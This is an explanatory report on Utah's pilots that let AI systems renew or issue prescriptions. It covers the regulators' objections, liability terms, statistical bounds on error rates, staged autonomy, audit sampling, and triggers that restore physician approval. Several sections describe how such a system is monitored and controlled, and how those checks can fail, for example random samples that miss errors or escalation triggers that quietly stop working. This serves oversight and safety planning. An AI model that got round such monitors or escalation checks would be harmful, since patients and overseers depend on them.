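In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment, because a patient who keeps refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also objected that it learned about the agreement only after the system went live.

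The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This is a good answer for patients in the first phase, but the Board's main objection applies to the later phases, when the AI would send renewals before any physician had seen them. The Board has since set up a working group that discusses the pilots with the Office.

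Critics also doubt that the system has enough information about its patients. Drug Topics (2026) reports the objection that the system, unlike a pharmacist, can't measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received but omits most of her medical history, such as blood test results and notes from a recent hospital stay.

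The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) concedes that missing records matter most for long-term illness, which Doctronic's patients have, but it advises against requiring full records. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a requirement could exclude many of them. Pharmacists, telehealth services and busy clinics also renew prescriptions without full records. The Office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and that it record the reasons of patients who decline.

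The memo also relies on the drug list, which it describes as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the signed list includes lisinopril, losartan and spironolactone, all of which can raise potassium, and doctors normally order blood tests for patients who take them.

In the memo, the Office also proposes stricter rules for particular drugs. Patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of their first refill and a physician visit at 90 days. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and has since done so. A clinic could copy this approach, because adding a condition for one drug is much less burdensome than requiring a signature on every renewal.

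Federal law is another problem. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state sandbox can't waive federal requirements. She also asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA permission. A deployer elsewhere shouldn't treat the FDA's restraint as permission, since the agency can change its mind.

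The pilots have also exposed a conflict over liability. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals. Its contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids such disclaimers from the start. Nonalgorithmic reports that Utah's draft law for 2027 would go further and hold the company liable as a provider.

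### What a run without errors can prove

Suppose that Nolla's first 100 patients all receive a suitable prescription. The system may be excellent, or it may have been lucky. If a system is wrong in a share *p* of cases, and its errors are independent, the chance of no errors in *n* cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

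Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It gives these bounds:

| Cases without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Where this number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Nolla's approval stage |
| 250 | 1.2% | Doctronic's approval stage for one drug group |
| 500 | 0.6% | Nolla's first two stages |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | Doctronic's first two phases, as signed |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | The clinic group's limit for renewals |

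After 100 prescriptions without an error, the true error rate could still be 3%, sixty times the clinic group's 0.05% limit. A system that is wrong once in 200 cases has a 61% chance of completing 100 cases without an error and an 8% chance of completing 500.

A single error greatly increases the number of cases needed. To show an error rate below 0.05%, the clinics would need about 9,500 cases with no more than one error, or about 12,600 with no more than two.

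These figures assume that reviewers notice every error. If reviewers notice 80% of errors, the clinics need about 7,500 cases in which reviewers find nothing wrong. They need about 12,000 if reviewers notice 50%, and about 40,000 if reviewers notice 15%. A clinic doesn't know which of these numbers applies unless it has measured how many errors its reviewers notice, for example by planting some.

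Utah addressed another weakness in Doctronic's first phase by counting renewals separately for each drug group. Under the old rule, 250 renewals of antihistamines and vitamins could have helped blood thinners advance. The new rule is clearly better, but a group can still mix safe drugs with dangerous ones. If only 50 of 250 heart and blood pressure renewals are for lisinopril, and none of them contains an error, the upper bound on that drug's error rate is still about 6%.

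### What an agreement rate measures

Utah's numerical tests measure agreement with physicians, which differs from accuracy. A fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the tests for Legion. Legion could pass the first with four disagreements in 250 requests and the second with nine in 1,000. If all nine were wrong renewals, the error rate would be 0.9%, or 18 times the clinic group's limit. The disagreements might instead be cases in which either decision was reasonable.

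Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. A buyer can't tell whether this is good without knowing what happened in the other cases. In those, the system might have chosen a slightly stronger cream than the physician preferred, or prescribed tretinoin to a pregnant patient.

The clinic also needs to compare the AI's agreement rate with how often physicians agree with each other. It can measure this by having two physicians judge each case independently, without seeing the AI's recommendation. If the two physicians choose the same acne treatment in only 90% of cases, a system that agrees with one of them 95% of the time may be copying that physician's habits.

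The clinic should therefore have someone independent of the developer sort disagreements by how much harm they could have caused. It can then set a loose limit on differences of preference and a very strict one on dangerous errors.

Utah does something like this by also requiring that Nolla miss no *hard stops*, the conditions that must block a prescription. But few patients may have these conditions. If only ten of the first 500 do and the system catches all ten, it could still be missing up to 26% of such cases. The clinic could also test the system, without risk to anyone, on several hundred invented patients who are pregnant, under 18 or allergic to the drug.

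### Starting with less evidence

Asking physicians to approve 6,000 acne prescriptions before the system may issue one itself would make little sense. A deployer can decide how much evidence it needs by working out how much harm the next stage could do. If the error rate is at its upper bound:

expected serious harms = actions in the next stage × upper bound × share of errors that cause serious harm

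Suppose Doctronic's system completes 250 renewals without an error, then handles one renewal each for 1,000 patients. At an error rate of 1.2%, about 12 of those renewals would be wrong. If one wrong renewal in 50 causes serious harm, as the clinic group's doctors estimated for their own patients, this second stage would cause 0.24 serious harms on average.

Suppose that Nolla's first 100 prescriptions are all suitable and the next 400 patients receive one each. At a 3% error rate, about 12 of these would also be wrong. But if one wrong acne prescription in 2,000 causes serious harm (an invented figure), the stage would cause an expected 0.006 serious harms, a fortieth as many. Nolla can therefore justify moving to the next stage after fewer cases.

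The drug limits do much to keep errors reversible. Most patients who react badly to an acne cream can stop using it, and the irritation heals. The exclusions are meant to remove patients for whom an error would be harder to reverse, but they depend on accurate information, and a patient may not know that she is pregnant. The system might also mistake a different skin disease for acne, which could delay the right treatment for weeks.

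The same reasoning supports the last stage less strongly, because that stage has no fixed number of patients. If the clinic group had completed 1,250 renewals without an error, the upper bound on its error rate would be 0.24%. At 100,000 renewals a year, that could mean 240 wrong renewals and about five serious harms, but its leaders tolerate only one. The group could keep reviewing every renewal after the system issues it until about 6,000 had been completed without an error. It could also cap the system at about 21,000 renewals a year, which would keep expected serious harms to one even at the upper bound.

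The group should record this calculation in its autonomy safety case and update it as cases accumulate. The upper bound is deliberately pessimistic because patients in the next stage bear the risk if the clinic's estimate is too low.

### Limits on what the system can do

The system's account should be able to send prescriptions without prior approval only for the drugs, doses and quantities that have reached the stage allowing it. If vitamins have moved to the stage where physicians review prescriptions after they are sent, but blood thinners have not, the pharmacy connection should reject any blood thinner prescription that lacks a physician's signature.

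A cap on volume should depend on how much harm a single fault could do before the next check. If one wrong prescription renewal in 50 causes serious harm and the leaders will accept no more than one such harm from a fault, the system should send no more than 50 renewals between checks. A group that sends 300 a day would then need six short checks a day, by a pharmacist or reliable software.

A limit on the quantity of a drug prescribed is the closest equivalent to a bank's cap on the value of transfers. A 30-day supply exposes the patient to a wrong decision for a third as long as a 90-day supply, which is why Utah's memo proposes it for a patient's first refill of certain blood thinners. But the patient then has to request refills more often and has more chances to run out.

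Some conditions should always send a case to a person, however confident the system is. Legion's system must stop if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. Utah writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating fewer cases. A clinic should track the escalation rate, because a fall from 12% to 4% could mean that the system has improved or that a trigger has stopped working.

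**Logging.** Doctronic's agreement provides for a record of every decision point. To be useful in an investigation, a clinic's log should include the versions of the model and drug list, the records the system retrieved, any it failed to retrieve, and the reason for the decision. If the log holds only the final renewal, someone reviewing the case a month later may blame the system for ignoring a blood result that was added to the patient's record after the renewal.

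The shutdown procedure that NIST recommends under Manage 2.4 should cover renewals already sent, because turning off the model does not cancel 80 prescriptions waiting at pharmacies. Staff should rehearse the whole procedure and time it, since the volume cap depends on how quickly they can act.

### What a random sample can find

Once the clinic stops reviewing every action, most errors pass without anyone looking at them. Suppose a pharmacist checks 50 random renewals a week:

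| Share of renewals that are wrong | Chance that one week's sample includes an error | Chance over four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 63% |
| 1% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 92% | Over 99% |

A weekly sample of 50 will usually reveal a sudden collapse, such as a faulty update that makes one renewal in 20 wrong, but it doesn't reliably distinguish a system that meets the 0.05% limit from one with an error rate ten times as high. Managers can see clean samples every week for months and feel reassured while the error rate is far above the limit.

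The table also assumes that the pharmacist recognises every error in the sample. When 1% of renewals are wrong, recognising only 80% of errors lowers her chance of finding one in a week from 39% to 33%.

A fixed percentage can be misleading too. A 10% sample of 20,000 monthly renewals is 2,000, which is a substantial test. A 10% sample of 200 is only 20, so the clinic should set a minimum number as well as a percentage. It can also review extra renewals from high-risk groups, such as patients with kidney disease. It should count these separately, because including them in the overall rate would make the system look worse than it is.

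### Other ways to notice a problem

Complaints are easy to collect and can reveal problems that no reviewer thought to check for. Doctronic must tell patients how to complain to the state and report any harm it learns about. But patients mostly complain about what they notice, such as a late renewal or the wrong tablets. A patient whose potassium is rising feels well until she is in danger, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence of safety.

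Outcome data can reveal harm that both the system and its reviewers missed. The clinics could compare hospital admissions and abnormal blood results between patients whose prescriptions the system renewed and similar patients whose prescriptions a doctor renewed. The comparison would take months, and the groups may differ in other ways. For example, patients who choose an AI service might be younger or unable to find a doctor.

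Software can quickly check every prescription renewal against the patient's record. It can also raise an alarm if the system's approval rate suddenly rises, for example from 85% to 97%. Doctronic also proposed using a language model to review every conversation, though that model may miss the same problems as the one it reviews.

NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4, 2026) divides monitoring into six areas: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. A pharmacist's review of a sample of renewals mainly tests functionality, so the clinic also has to check whether the laboratory connection works, whether reviewers still read what they check, and whether people have learned to fool the system with photographs of someone else's pill bottle.

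AI 800-4 mostly describes unsolved problems, such as logs scattered across different systems and the difficulty of expanding human monitoring as quickly as organisations deploy AI. A clinic can use the six areas to find gaps in its own monitoring plan, but the document doesn't provide a ready-made standard.

### When approval has to return

A clinic should decide in advance which events will restore the requirement for human approval. Otherwise, managers will make that decision when the queue is long and the system's failure is embarrassing. Utah's FAQ gives a good example for pilots like Nolla's. A severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach must be reported to regulators within 24 hours. It also immediately pauses autonomous prescribing and returns every prescription to physician review.

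The clinic group could adopt rules such as these:

| Trigger | Example | What needs approval again | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | The system renews a drug despite a recorded allergy | Every renewal | A known cause, a repair and a new test |
| Change in patients | A nursing home joins the group | Renewals for its residents | Enough correct decisions for similar patients |
| Model update | The developer replaces the language model | Every renewal the new model handles | A test on past requests, then a short approval stage |
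| Failed audit | Two wrong renewals in 12 weekly samples | Every renewal | An investigation and a larger clean sample |

If the system's error rate is exactly at the 0.05% limit, a weekly audit of 50 renewals is unlikely to find an error, but a year of weekly audits has about a 73% chance of finding at least one. Withdrawing all authority after every error would therefore often shut down an acceptable system. The group could respond to one error by requiring human approval again for the drug concerned and checking several hundred more renewals. If the system were at the limit, audits would find two errors within 12 weeks only about 4% of the time, so that result justifies requiring approval again for everything.

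An incident rule works only if staff recognise incidents. NIST discussed the subject in a 2026 workshop report, but each deployer still needs a definition that fits its own work. For prescription renewals, the definition should include near misses, such as a pharmacist noticing a dangerous renewal before the patient collects it. The system's error is the same whether or not the patient is harmed, and the next pharmacist may not notice it.

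Withdrawal can be partial. If the fault affects one laboratory's potassium results, the group can require approval for patients who use that laboratory and let other renewals continue without it. When staff don't know the cause, they can't tell which renewals are safe, so a partial withdrawal might let unsafe ones through.

### Planned changes to medical devices

A software update can make earlier test results invalid. For AI that counts as a medical device, a developer normally needs new FDA permission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since Congress changed the law in 2022, the FDA can instead authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device, and the developer may then make the changes listed in the plan without asking again.

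In guidance on AI devices that it finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing it, including the results it must achieve
- an assessment of its benefits and risks, and of how the developer will reduce the risks.

For example, the maker of an eye test might plan to retrain its software for a new camera, provided that sensitivity on a fixed set of photographs stays above 85%. The plan couldn't cover using the software to detect glaucoma, because that would be a new purpose.

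Under the FDA's approach, a developer can follow its plan exactly and still invalidate a hospital's own tests, because the plan rests on the developer's data. A hospital's contract should therefore require notice of every update and give the hospital the right to delay the update or return to the previous version.

A clinic can write a similar plan even if its software is not a medical device. The plan would list the changes the clinic expects, such as a new model or ten more drugs, and the test each must pass. If the clinic has kept 6,000 past requests with agreed answers, it can test a new model on all of them in a day or so instead of waiting months for new cases. It should keep those requests away from the developer, who could otherwise tune the model to them, and replace old ones as patients and drugs change.

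### Having people to take the work back

The group can return to requiring approval only if doctors have time to give it. At 100,000 renewals a year, the group handles about 385 each working day. If a doctor needs two minutes for each, restoring approval would take about 13 hours of doctors' time a day. A group that cut those hours when it introduced the system will be under heavy pressure to leave a faulty system running, because otherwise patients would run out of tablets.

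The group could avoid keeping 13 hours of doctors' time in reserve by arranging cover with a telehealth service, training pharmacists to handle the simplest requests where the law allows, and dealing first with patients who have only a few days' supply left. State law may also allow more time. In Utah, a pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation, either as a 30-day supply or in the quantity last dispensed.

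The amount of work doctors could take over should limit how far the group expands the system's authority. If the group can find only five hours of doctors' time at short notice, those doctors can approve about 150 prescription renewals a day. The group should not let the system handle many more than that alone unless the remaining patients can safely wait or get an emergency supply.
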